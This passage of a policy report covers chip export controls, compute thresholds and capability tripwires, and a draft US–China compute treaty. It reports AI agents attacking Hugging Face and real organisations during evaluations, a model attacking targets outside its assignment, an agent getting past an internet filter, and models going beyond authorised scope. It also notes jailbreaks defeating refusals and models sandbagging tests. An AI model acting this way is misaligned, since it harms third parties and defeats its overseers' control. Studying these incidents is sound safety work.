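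Comparing AI models avoids these assumptions. One can count the months between the first American model to reach a certain test score and the first Chinese model to match it. But this doesn't isolate the effect of the controls, because Chinese developers may have reached their scores using American chips. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes a study that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese models suggesting that developers had trained them on Blackwell chips. If the study is right, a short lag partly reflects how easily companies got around the controls, and is weaker evidence of what they could do with Chinese hardware.

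Comparisons that use only open models, which anyone can download, may miss the best model in either country, because American companies usually keep their best models closed and a Chinese company could do the same. Tests also lose their value once the leading models on both sides score close to the maximum.

### Do the controls slow China or help it catch up?

Chinese companies want more American chips than they can get. Martin Lau, the president of Tencent, said the November rule "sets everyone back in China". Smugglers have moved billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia servers through Southeast Asia. In a recent case mentioned by Suri, someone used a hair dryer to peel off serial-number labels and stick them elsewhere. Smugglers would not go to this trouble if Chinese chips were just as good.

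The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rule might cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion the next year, as The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports. Even the lower figure is more than four times Nvidia's direct Hopper sales to China, annualised from the October quarter. The forecast loss includes some sales unrelated to China, but its size suggests that Chinese buyers had been getting around the controls on a large scale through other countries.

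Dmitri Alperovitch, who chairs a Washington think tank, urged Congress in April to close such loopholes. He calls selling China cutting-edge chips "the modern equivalent of selling rockets to the Soviets during the moon race" in Bloomberg Law's *Congress Urged to Pass Stricter AI Export Controls Against China* (2026). McGuire told a House committee in *Protecting the Foundation* that controls on chips and chipmaking equipment are among the most powerful U.S. tools in the technological competition with China.

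The main objection is that the controls give China a reason to replace American technology. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* concludes that the controls have made limited progress towards their goals but have "clearly accelerated" China's drive for self-reliance. That drive predates the controls. Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) reports that Beijing adopted a national semiconductor policy in 2014. China would have tried to replace American chips anyway, but probably with less urgency and less help from its own technology companies, which had been happy to buy from Nvidia.

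Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, argued that keeping American companies out of China would help their Chinese competitors. He had an interest in saying so, but the argument doesn't depend on his motives. If Chinese developers write software for Huawei's chips, Washington can no longer threaten to cut them off, and Huawei may eventually offer other countries an alternative to Nvidia.

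The H200 sales partly tested the argument that access to good American chips slows substitution. If it does, Chinese companies should have bought the H200 in large numbers and ordered less from Huawei, but Beijing kept most of the chips out. Huang's side could reply that the offer came too late, because three years of restrictions and the abrupt changes over the H20 had already shown Beijing that Washington might cut off supplies at any time. That is probably true, but then relaxing the controls now would do little to undo the damage.

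The controls have cost the United States less commercially than one might expect. China once provided at least a fifth of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, yet in early 2026 the company reported 73% growth with almost no Chinese sales. Kress said the November rule would not reduce Nvidia's total revenue because other customers were waiting for the chips. The cost could rise if the worldwide chip shortage ended.

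The controls have probably preserved a lead over China in computing power while making China work harder to end it. How long the lead lasts depends mostly on the controls on chipmaking equipment. Beijing can refuse American chips to protect Huawei, but Chinese factories still struggle to replace the machines they cannot import. The equipment controls need Dutch and Japanese cooperation, which Washington does not fully have. In February 2026, two House committee chairmen warned of gaps in the controls, according to Business Standard's *US lawmakers push for tighter curbs on China's access to chipmaking tools* (2026). A bill introduced in April would tighten the American rules and align allies' rules with them, according to FDD's *Congress Targets Advanced Chip-Making Equipment To Stifle Chinese Progress in AI Race* (2026).

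### China's rare-earth controls

China has chokepoints of its own. It supplied 99% of the world's gallium in 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends ban on rare earth exports to the U.S*. It also dominates the processing of heavy rare earths, metals used in electric motors, missile guidance and advanced chips. In December 2024, the same month as the American rule on memory, Beijing banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. In April 2025, after Trump raised tariffs, it began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets made from them.

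China took its boldest step on 9 October 2025, ten days after BIS had extended its blacklist to companies at least half owned by those already on it. Beijing announced that foreign companies would need a Chinese licence even to ship goods between other countries, if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of the goods' value. A $30,000 machine containing $30 worth of Chinese rare earths would have needed a licence. The requirement closely resembled the American foreign direct product rule. Trump threatened a 100% tariff in response.

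Trump and Xi Jinping reached a truce in South Korea at the end of October 2025. Clark Hill's *China Hits "Pause" On Rare-Earth Export Controls* (2025) reports that Beijing suspended its October controls for a year, and then its ban on exports of gallium and other metals until 27 November 2026. Swanson's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year* (2025) reports that the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended its ownership rule until 10 November 2026. China's own export restrictions had won a concession on US export controls as well as on tariffs. Beijing lifted only part of those restrictions in return, and Antena 3's *China suspendă mai multe restricții în exportul de pământuri rare* reports that it kept the licensing requirements it had introduced in April.

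Beijing extended the expiring suspensions by only two months. On 9 November 2026 it postponed the October controls until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*. A week later BIS issued its rule on rented chips, and China's commerce ministry promised unspecified countermeasures. But on 24 November the ministry also extended the suspension of the gallium, germanium and antimony ban, until 27 January. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund told Voice of America (*China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals*, 2026) that the extension did not dismantle the Chinese controls, since general licensing and a ban on sales to American military users remained.

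Washington tightened its chip controls in November despite Beijing's threat to cut off minerals, though the threat may have discouraged harsher measures. Beijing has a reason to use cut-offs sparingly, because a long one would push other countries to build their own refineries, just as American controls have pushed China to build its own chips. On 25 November Washington announced plans for a 20% tariff on China, and Beijing reserved the right to respond. The trade truce and the suspension of the rare-earth controls both expire on 10 January 2027.

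## Do compute and capability thresholds work as tripwires for AI?

Several laws use compute thresholds as tripwires, imposing duties on developers whose training runs exceed them. AI companies have also set their own tripwires, based on what their models can do, and these had their first serious tests in 2026.

### Why the law measures training

A regulator would ideally treat models according to how dangerous they are, but nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* that training compute is a suitable measure for regulation because developers can estimate it before training, outsiders can verify it afterwards, and it is hard to reduce without making the model worse.

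The European Commission's (2025) guidelines for developers give two ways to estimate the total compute for a training run, one from the hardware and one from the model's architecture. Suppose a developer plans to run 10,000 chips for 30 days. Each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second but achieves 40% of that in practice, so the run will take just over 10²⁵ FLOP. The second method uses the fact that training takes roughly six operations per parameter (a number that training adjusts) for each token (a piece of a word) in the data. A model with 115 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens would also need just over 10²⁵ FLOP. Cloud companies already bill customers by the chip-hour, so their records could confirm the figure later.

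A high threshold also spares small developers, since the European Commission estimates that a model of this size costs tens of millions of euros to train.

But compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do. Prediction errors fall smoothly as compute grows, while particular abilities can appear abruptly. Early versions of GPT-3 could barely do arithmetic, and performance rose well above chance only at about 2 × 10²² FLOP. Some small, specialised models are also dangerous despite using little compute. Pistillo and colleagues describe MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool that found tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours when researchers set it to look for toxic molecules instead of safe ones.

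### Three laws and a revoked order

President Biden introduced the first compute threshold in October 2023, in an executive order that called for reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office.

The EU's AI Act has a lower general threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. The European Commission's *Article 51*, as it stood in July 2026, presumes that a model trained with more compute than this has "high impact capabilities" and so poses a systemic risk. Its developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or expecting to reach it, according to PPC Land. The law firm Freshfields notes that the developer may have to do this before training is complete.

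California and New York both set their compute thresholds at 10²⁶. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the Californian law. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the final version of the state's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, after amendments that brought it closer to California's law, as the law firm Davis Polk explains. The table uses the amended text in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026).

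| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations |
| Main duties | Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, secure it against theft | Publish a report on each new model; large developers also publish and follow a safety framework | As in California, plus a disclosure statement from large developers |
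| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Without undue delay | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Changing the threshold | The Commission can do it | The legislature, with official advice every year from 2027 | The legislature, with official reports every year from 2028 |
| Start | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

These laws allow training runs above the threshold, but crossing it triggers tests and paperwork. Any further consequences depend on what officials do with the information. By contrast, a draft treaty by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian research group, would forbid training runs above a threshold.

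California and New York require large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to comply with the safety frameworks they publish. Brookings describes California's law, SB 53, as an attempt to make years of voluntary promises enforceable by the state. But the companies write these frameworks themselves and can weaken them if they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The penalties are also small. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. New York can fine up to $3 million for repeated violations.

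### How quickly does a threshold go out of date?

Suppose a developer needs 10²⁶ FLOP today to produce a model with some dangerous ability. Researchers keep finding better training methods, so the same ability takes less compute each year. If training efficiency improves threefold a year, the developer will need 10²⁶ ÷ 3², or about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, after two years. If it improves sixfold a year, the developer will need 10²⁶ ÷ 6², or about 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the thresholds in all three laws.

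Nobody knows very precisely how fast algorithms are improving. Pistillo and colleagues cite research in which better algorithms were worth a doubling of compute every nine months. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates about eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. The table shows how much difference this makes.

| Rate of improvement | Factor per year | Compute needed after two years | Time until a tenth of the compute is enough |
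|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 14 months | 1.8 | 3.0 × 10²⁵ | 3.9 years |
| Doubling every 9 months | 2.5 | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | 2.5 years |
| Threefold a year | 3 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.1 years |
| Doubling every 5 months | 5.3 | 3.6 × 10²⁴ | 1.4 years |
| Sixfold a year | 6 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 1.3 years |

Threefold is therefore close to the central estimates, and sixfold is a little beyond the fast end of the interval. Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict text, so progress on a specific ability, such as finding software flaws, could be faster or slower.

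The compute used to train leading models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024, so a fixed threshold covers more models every year. In 2017 only two models exceeded 10²³ FLOP, but more than 200 did by the time Pistillo and colleagues wrote. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably exceed the EU threshold within months.

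These two trends would require moving the threshold in opposite directions. The Commission says its threshold is meant to capture the most advanced models, which would require raising it over time. Capturing every model with a certain dangerous ability would instead require lowering it, because models need less and less compute to reach that ability. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany have pushed for a higher number to ease the burden on their own companies. The United States similarly raised its old limit on computer speed as the market advanced, which kept licensing manageable but did not resolve the security question.

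The Commission has been slow to decide what to do about the threshold. In July 2025 it planned to brief member states on an update that September. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year. In April 2026 the Commission still hadn't committed to a change, and in July the threshold in the law was still 10²⁵. At a threefold improvement in efficiency a year, the compute needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds during that year of delay.

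### Compute spent after training

Developers can improve a finished model cheaply, for example by training it further on selected tasks or teaching it to use tools. Pistillo and colleagues report that current methods can improve a model as much as using 5 to 30 times the training compute would. A model trained with 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well below the EU threshold, could then perform like one trained with between 2 × 10²⁵ and 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

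All three laws count at least some of this later training. They don't count inference, the computation a model does each time it answers. Suppose a model has a 5% chance per attempt of finding a working way to break into a program, and the attacker can easily check whether an attempt works. With 50 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%. Those attempts take 50 times as much computation as a single one, but none of it counts toward the training total.

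Developers can also stay under a compute threshold through distillation, which means training a new, smaller model on the outputs of a more capable one. This can take much less compute. An earlier version of New York's legislation, published by the State Senate, covered any model distilled from a frontier model. The final definition omits that clause. It counts further training of an existing model, but might not cover a distilled model trained from scratch.

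Defenders of compute thresholds accept most of this. Pistillo and colleagues want regulators to use the threshold as a filter that picks out models for closer inspection, and to update it regularly. They also mention a safety buffer, which would start oversight well below the level of concern. To allow for a thirtyfold improvement after training, a regulator worried about models at 10²⁶ FLOP would have to start oversight at about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Another proposal is to count "effective compute", which adjusts for better methods much as economists adjust prices for inflation, but there is no agreed way to calculate it.

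The reply is convincing for the EU, where the Commission can change the threshold and can also designate a model below it that is as capable as those above it. It is weaker for the two American states, where the definitions depend on compute alone and only the legislature can change them. An annual report to lawmakers is a slow safeguard when the compute required may fall by two-thirds in the same year.

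### Karnofsky's six tripwires

Testing what a model can do measures danger more directly than counting the compute used to train it. In an "if-then commitment", a company promises to have particular safeguards in place if a model has a certain capability, and to delay the model if necessary. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024), Karnofsky proposes six capabilities that could trigger these commitments.

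| Tripwire capability | Hardest practical test |
|---|---|
| Guiding a non-expert through making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon | Novices attempt safe laboratory tasks of similar difficulty, with and without the model |
| Raising the weapons programmes of several moderately resourced states to the level of top experts in 2023 | Less expert specialists attempt tasks that normally require top experts |
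| Raising such a state's remote cyber operations to the level of the best intelligence services | Specialists use the model to attack organisations that have agreed to it |
| Greatly speeding up the discovery of valuable software vulnerabilities, or of ways to exploit them | Vulnerability researchers work with the model to see if they find more |
| Making professional persuasion far cheaper for the same effect | Experts try to beat the usual cost per vote changed, in a randomised trial |
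| Doing all the work of a top company's AI research teams at similar cost, or greatly accelerating AI progress | The model attempts real research tasks, while developers watch for faster progress |

Karnofsky looked for capabilities that might emerge fairly soon and would be hard to make safe. Each also had to pose a substantial chance of a catastrophe costing over $10 billion, or a non-trivial chance of one costing over $100 billion. He calls the result a sketch and expects further analysis to change it. He discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI.

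Karnofsky calls the tests in the right-hand column limit evals. Most existing tests were much easier, such as multiple-choice questions about biology. A model that fails an easy test is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes may still be far from able to help anyone build a weapon. He argues that if a model passes the hardest test anyone can practically run, its developer should assume a strong possibility that it has the dangerous capability.

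Even so, capability tests have problems that compute thresholds don't. Different testers can reach different results, a developer can train a model to do badly on a known test, and proving that a model lacks an ability is very hard. The wording of a capability threshold also leaves room for judgement. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (2026) said that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but concluded that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Karnofsky's second tripwire uses similar language about uplift, so a company using his list might have been closer to acting.

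He deliberately sets aside enforcement and accountability. By 2026 these had become the more pressing problem.

### Anthropic changes its promise

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to include a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards for a dangerous model. A new version took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the new version drops that pledge and that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic's own account, *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), describes a policy built around published safety roadmaps and risk reports.

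The argument for the change is that a company that pauses alone can lose its lead to a rival. Suppose Anthropic is two months ahead and needs three months to develop safeguards. If it pauses alone, the rival ends up a month ahead, possibly with no safeguards. If both pause for three months, Anthropic keeps its lead and both have time to make their models safer.

Transformer, an AI policy publication, headlined its article *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026). Critics argue that a promise to pause only with a significant lead lapses when it would be most useful, because developers are most tempted to cut corners when they are closely matched. If every leading company adopted this condition and none had a significant lead, none would have to pause, even if they would all prefer to pause together. Anthropic would also be the judge of its own lead.

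Both sides are partly right, and the example suggests that the remedy is an agreement between rivals. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed something like this in September in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to only the first of these on its own, according to ANI. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match it.

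### OpenAI reaches "Critical"

OpenAI sets its tripwires in its Preparedness Framework, where the highest level of danger is "Critical". The April 2025 version required the company to halt further development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet strengthened controls, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). The pause followed Karnofsky's logic, since OpenAI acted on a possibility it couldn't exclude. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra was its first model at the Critical level for cyber, and on 3 September it began releasing the model.

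OpenAI's solution was to keep the dangerous abilities from most users. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that only a small group of testers would get the full capabilities. On this view, the release is compatible with the framework because the safeguards were ready before the public had the model.

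One objection is that refusals are an unreliable safeguard. Karnofsky noted in 2024 that certain patterns of dialogue could get commercial models to help with nearly any task, and called reliable refusal an unsolved problem. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) describes a另 second problem, found by Britain's AI Security Institute. With OpenAI's cyber filters switched off, a pre-release Astra attacked targets outside its assignment without being asked to in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The result does not show that the public version would behave this way, but refusing harmful requests is a less obvious remedy for a model that attacks without being asked.

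OpenAI also decided whether Astra was Critical and whether its safeguards were good enough. That is like letting Iran decide when it had broken the uranium limits and what the penalty should be. OpenAI did, however, report against its own commercial interest.

### The pauses of 2026

Companies stopped some of their work in 2026, usually after something had gone wrong. In July, OpenAI agents in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR, which tests AI systems, counted about 1,200 agents, of which about 700 joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, 2026). Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured evaluations.

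| Date announced or reported | Company | What it stopped | What had happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI | Internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls | It could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities |
| 18 August | OpenAI | Release-focused training of its latest models, for two weeks | The Hugging Face attack and the warning about Astra |
| 31 August | Anthropic | External cyber evaluations, and riskier training tasks for several weeks | The breaches during its evaluations |
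| 25 September | OpenAI | All other training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models | An agent in training got past an internet filter |
| 28 September | OpenAI | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in tests |

Only the 7 August pause clearly followed from a capability threshold. Sources disagree about what caused the 25 September pause. The Press Trust of India, using OpenAI's report, traced it to an agent that had contacted an outside chatbot five days earlier, while the Associated Press linked it to incidents in which agents had probed US government websites.

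These pauses weaken the claim that competition makes it impossible for a company to stop alone. Anthropic paused some of its work six months after dropping its general pledge, and OpenAI put off a major release. But most of the pauses were short or partial, and the companies chose the terms, so the pauses are weak evidence that a company would stop for a year while a rival caught up.

### Missed signals and changed responses

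A tripwire can fail because nobody notices a crossing. On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed the July attack, but OpenAI didn't work out until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. A model that stays below a compute threshold through distillation could also escape notice. Better measurement would help in these cases, through lower thresholds, harder tests or closer monitoring of agents.

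Better measurement would have helped much less with Anthropic's pledge, because the company changed how it would respond to a warning. The Rhineland guarantee failed in a similar way. The League Council confirmed the German breach within twelve days, but the guarantors had already lost interest. The remedy in such cases is to give someone else a say in the response, such as a regulator, a court or a rival bound by the same agreement. Astra is a mixed case because OpenAI noticed the danger and responded, but outsiders had little power to object if they thought the response inadequate.

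Incidents could serve as tripwires instead of thresholds, and they seem to persuade companies more than forecasts do. But they are a poor tripwire for biological weapons, because the first incident could be the catastrophe. The state laws also define reportable incidents narrowly. In most categories, someone must have died or been injured, or the incident must have caused catastrophic harm, such as a billion dollars of damage. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to subvert its controls, in a way that shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Unless the Hugging Face attack met that description, OpenAI would not have had to report it under either law.

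## What would a US–China compute agreement need in order to last?

Governments that want to slow AI development have the same difficulty as Anthropic, because a country that pauses alone may lose its lead. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, a third country might catch up in a couple of years. The team, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wants to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, AI much smarter than people at all mental tasks, until developers can do it safely. Its draft treaty would put the United States and China in charge of limiting training compute worldwide.

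The team accepts that neither government is ready to sign. But the draft contains numbers, deadlines and voting rules, so readers can check whether its parts would work together.

### The limits in the draft

The draft forbids any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of California's. Runs below 10²² FLOP need no permission. For a run between these limits, the developer must submit its code, data and compute estimate in advance, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve the run in writing. They check that the code uses only training methods on an approved list. A technical body can pause the run if the model shows worrying abilities.

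Developers could try to avoid the ban by continuing to train an older model. The draft therefore limits later training to 10²³ FLOP, even for models that existed before the agreement. By mid-2025, developers had trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and people could keep using them.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would need, so the agreement's compute ceiling leaves a wide margin. The ceiling is slightly below the compute used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, and a run of that size costs around a million dollars. This margin would also rule out many useful models, and a million-dollar run is much easier to hide than one that occupies 100,000 chips.

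The draft also controls training much more tightly than use. In 2025 Scher and colleagues thought existing models were not yet dangerous in the way they feared. If governments had signed the draft in late 2026, developers could have gone on running GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had classed as Critical for cyber. Scher and colleagues accept that once running a model can cause a catastrophe, an agreement has to control use too, which would require more intrusive checks.

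Better training methods would undermine any fixed ceiling, so each year inspectors would have to look for smaller groups of chips. The draft therefore restricts research into such methods. This restriction is probably the hardest part to verify. The team estimates that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for inspectors to interview and keep track of. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and some of this research needs only a few people and ordinary computers.

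If waiting would be dangerous, the technical body's director can lower the thresholds immediately, but the governing council has to approve the change for it to last more than 30 days. The council starts with two members, the United States and China, and each has a veto. This process is much faster than asking a legislature, but either government could block a reduction its own developers disliked.

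| Function | Parts of the draft |
|---|---|
| Buffer | A training ceiling well below the suspected danger level, restrictions on research, and possible caps on chip production |
| Tripwire | A run above the ceiling, an undeclared group of more than 16 advanced chips, an unapproved training method, or a refusal to admit inspectors |
| Response | A pause order, closer monitoring, surrender of chips, sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or military force |

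### How long would a breakout take?

Nvidia's H100 chip can do about 10¹⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP) a second. Running at 40% of that speed, a thousand chips would do 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP a second and reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 29 days. A hundred thousand chips would take about 7 hours.

Reaching the ceiling does not necessarily mean building something dangerous. The table uses 10²⁶ FLOP as a purely illustrative threshold for danger. The last column gives the team's views on finding the chips.

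| Hidden chips | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP | Could others find them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 495 years | Very difficult |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 7.9 years | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 2.9 days | 9.5 months | Probably |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | Yes, they are hard to hide |

The wide margin below the danger level makes slow inspection procedures tolerable. Suppose Washington suspects a hidden site in China and asks for an explanation. Beijing has five days to reply and, if the council then immediately approves an inspection, another 24 hours to let the inspectors in. In those six days, about 4,800 hidden chips could reach 10²⁴ FLOP, and a site of that size might be small enough to escape notice. But it would still need about 600 days to reach 10²⁶.

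The length of the buffer against secret cheating depends on how many chips are unaccounted for, and it can be dangerously short even when inspectors find nearly all of them. If a country has two million of these chips and inspectors account for 99%, the missing 20,000 could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 35 hours and 10²⁶ in less than five months.

A government could also break the agreement openly and use the chips it had declared. A million of them would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about three days. Destroying the world's AI chips and the factories that make them might lengthen the breakout time to a decade or more, but Scher and colleagues reject this because it would also end the chips' useful work. They rely instead on inspectors and on other governments being willing to act. They also mention kill switches that would let each side permanently shut down the other's chips, but leave these out of the draft.

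### Finding the chips and checking their use

Within 120 days, each government would have to put every group of more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, into declared sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. Each government would register the chips' locations, types and serial numbers, update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips.

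No such register exists. Sales records would be a starting point, and new chips would be fairly easy to track because so few companies make them. Older chips would be harder to track, especially those smuggled into China. Owners of smuggled chips would have to reveal how they got around American law in order to register them, so the agreement would probably need an amnesty.

Intelligence services can already look for large data centres by their buildings and power use. For smaller ones, the draft relies on domestic police, informants and inspections. Inspectors have long worked at nuclear sites, where the International Atomic Energy Agency has more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals, but nobody has set up a comparable system for AI data centres.

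Inspectors also need to know what the chips are doing. Training requires the chips to exchange far more data than running a finished model does, at least with 2025 methods. Slow cables between the chips would therefore let them answer users' questions but not train a large model. Inspectors could measure power and heat, or rerun some of the declared work to see whether the results match. They would find it much harder to tell whether a finished model is answering harmless questions or doing banned research.

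In the long run, chips might report their own use and location through hardware that the owner cannot tamper with. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that versions secure enough for use between rival states would take two to five years to develop, although weaker ones might be ready in months. In late 2025, they knew of no significant progress. Until the hardware is ready, the draft requires either that inspectors stay at the sites or that the owners switch the chips off.

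### What monitoring gives away

In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a proposed ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Inspections were needed because seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but each one was also a chance to spy. The treaty the two countries signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

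In *Proving the Negative*, an article for the military affairs site War on the Rocks, Daley (2026) uses this history to argue that better monitoring can make an AI agreement harder to reach. To check a training run, inspectors may want to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected and what they are working on. That information also shows how quickly a country could mobilise its computing power and how its best laboratory works. AI tools make it easier to extract such secrets, even from data collected years earlier.

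The monitored government therefore restricts access, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the other country use that doubt to demand more intrusive inspections, which revive the fear of spying. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials have defended even the present talks by saying they give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. That argument may persuade Washington, but it gives Beijing a reason to reveal as little as possible.

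The best answer to Daley's problem would be technology that shows compliance while revealing little else. If a data centre reported its activity every hour, a rival could work out when each experiment starts, how long it lasts and when the machines break down. A monthly report that it had done no banned run would reveal very little, but 10,000 chips could complete ten such runs between reports. A secure device could check the chips continuously and send a message only when a run approached the limit.

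The inspected side must be able to confirm that a verification device reveals whether that side is complying and almost nothing else, a property Daley calls filterability. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks of other information in six limited verification tasks, but have not shown that the method would work against a hostile state's intelligence services. Daley recommends that both sides test the equipment together before negotiating positions harden. Scientists did this for nuclear test monitoring, but it took them two decades.

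Daley's cycle is a plausible extrapolation from nuclear history, but no AI agreement exists in which to observe it. The argument is strongest for inspections inside laboratories and weaker for counting chips, since a chip count reveals less than a record of what each chip did. If it is right, governments should also decide early how large a secret training run they can tolerate missing. If they wait until they have built the equipment, opponents can cite any imaginable form of cheating as a reason to reject the deal.

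### Who could punish a violation?

The governing council can order closer monitoring, demand the surrender of chips, call for sanctions or recommend force. But its decisions require consensus, and the United States and China are its first two members. Either could block an inspection of its own territory or a finding that it had broken the agreement. The Korean armistice commission had the same weakness. Iran, by contrast, could not block an inspection under its nuclear deal even with Russian and Chinese support.

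The draft makes up for this by letting each power gather its own intelligence and requiring the technical body to share everything it learns with both. That would help them detect a violation, but if one of them broke the agreement, the other would have to respond without the council.

Sanctions are the least dangerous response, but they work slowly, and a thousand hidden chips could reach the ceiling in only 29 days. Sanctions between these two countries would also be expensive, because China can restrict rare earths in return, as it did in 2025. The United States already withholds its best chips from China, so it has less left to threaten China with.

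Suspension is quicker. Daley suggests suspending access to each other's markets, which would first require the two sides to open those markets further. A government could also suspend its own compliance, as NATO members eventually did with the conventional forces treaty. It could easily carry out this threat, because it would then be free to train larger models. But if it stopped sharing data and admitting inspectors, the other side would probably do the same, and both would lose the information they needed to avoid a race.

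Sabotage is the most drastic option. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, 2025) argues that rivals can deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening to disable any project that pursues it. The paper calls this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state could begin with covert cyberattacks on a training run and, if necessary, bomb the data centre. The threat needs no treaty or council vote, and a large data centre is an easy target.

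The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues includes a similar threat. A member with credible evidence of a banned project could use cyberattacks, seize chips or destroy equipment, normally after trying milder measures. It would have to say publicly what it was attacking and when it would stop, and the other members would promise not to retaliate if the action was proportionate.

That promise would be very hard to keep. Even if Beijing had agreed to such a clause, it would be unlikely to treat an American strike on a Chinese data centre as routine enforcement, and both countries have nuclear weapons. The attacker would also have to find the site before the developer finished a model and copied it elsewhere, because destroying the data centre after that would not undo the work.

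The threat of sabotage could also weaken verification. The draft would put chips in declared sites partly so that others could disable them more easily, so the register would also be a list of targets. Iran now associates inspectors with air strikes and has shut them out of the bombed sites. A government that expected attacks would have a similar reason to hide chips or spread them between many small sites. The threat of sabotage may deter an open dash for dominance, but an agreement that depended on it would encourage the secrecy that the agreement was meant to prevent.

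### What would each side gain?

The draft has no end date but provides for a review every three years. A member can withdraw with 12 months' notice, during which it must hand over its larger groups of chips and its chipmaking equipment or make them unusable. This condition is meant to stop a state from using membership to prepare for a race. But a superpower that had decided to leave would probably ignore the condition, and fear of the condition might keep both the US and China from signing.

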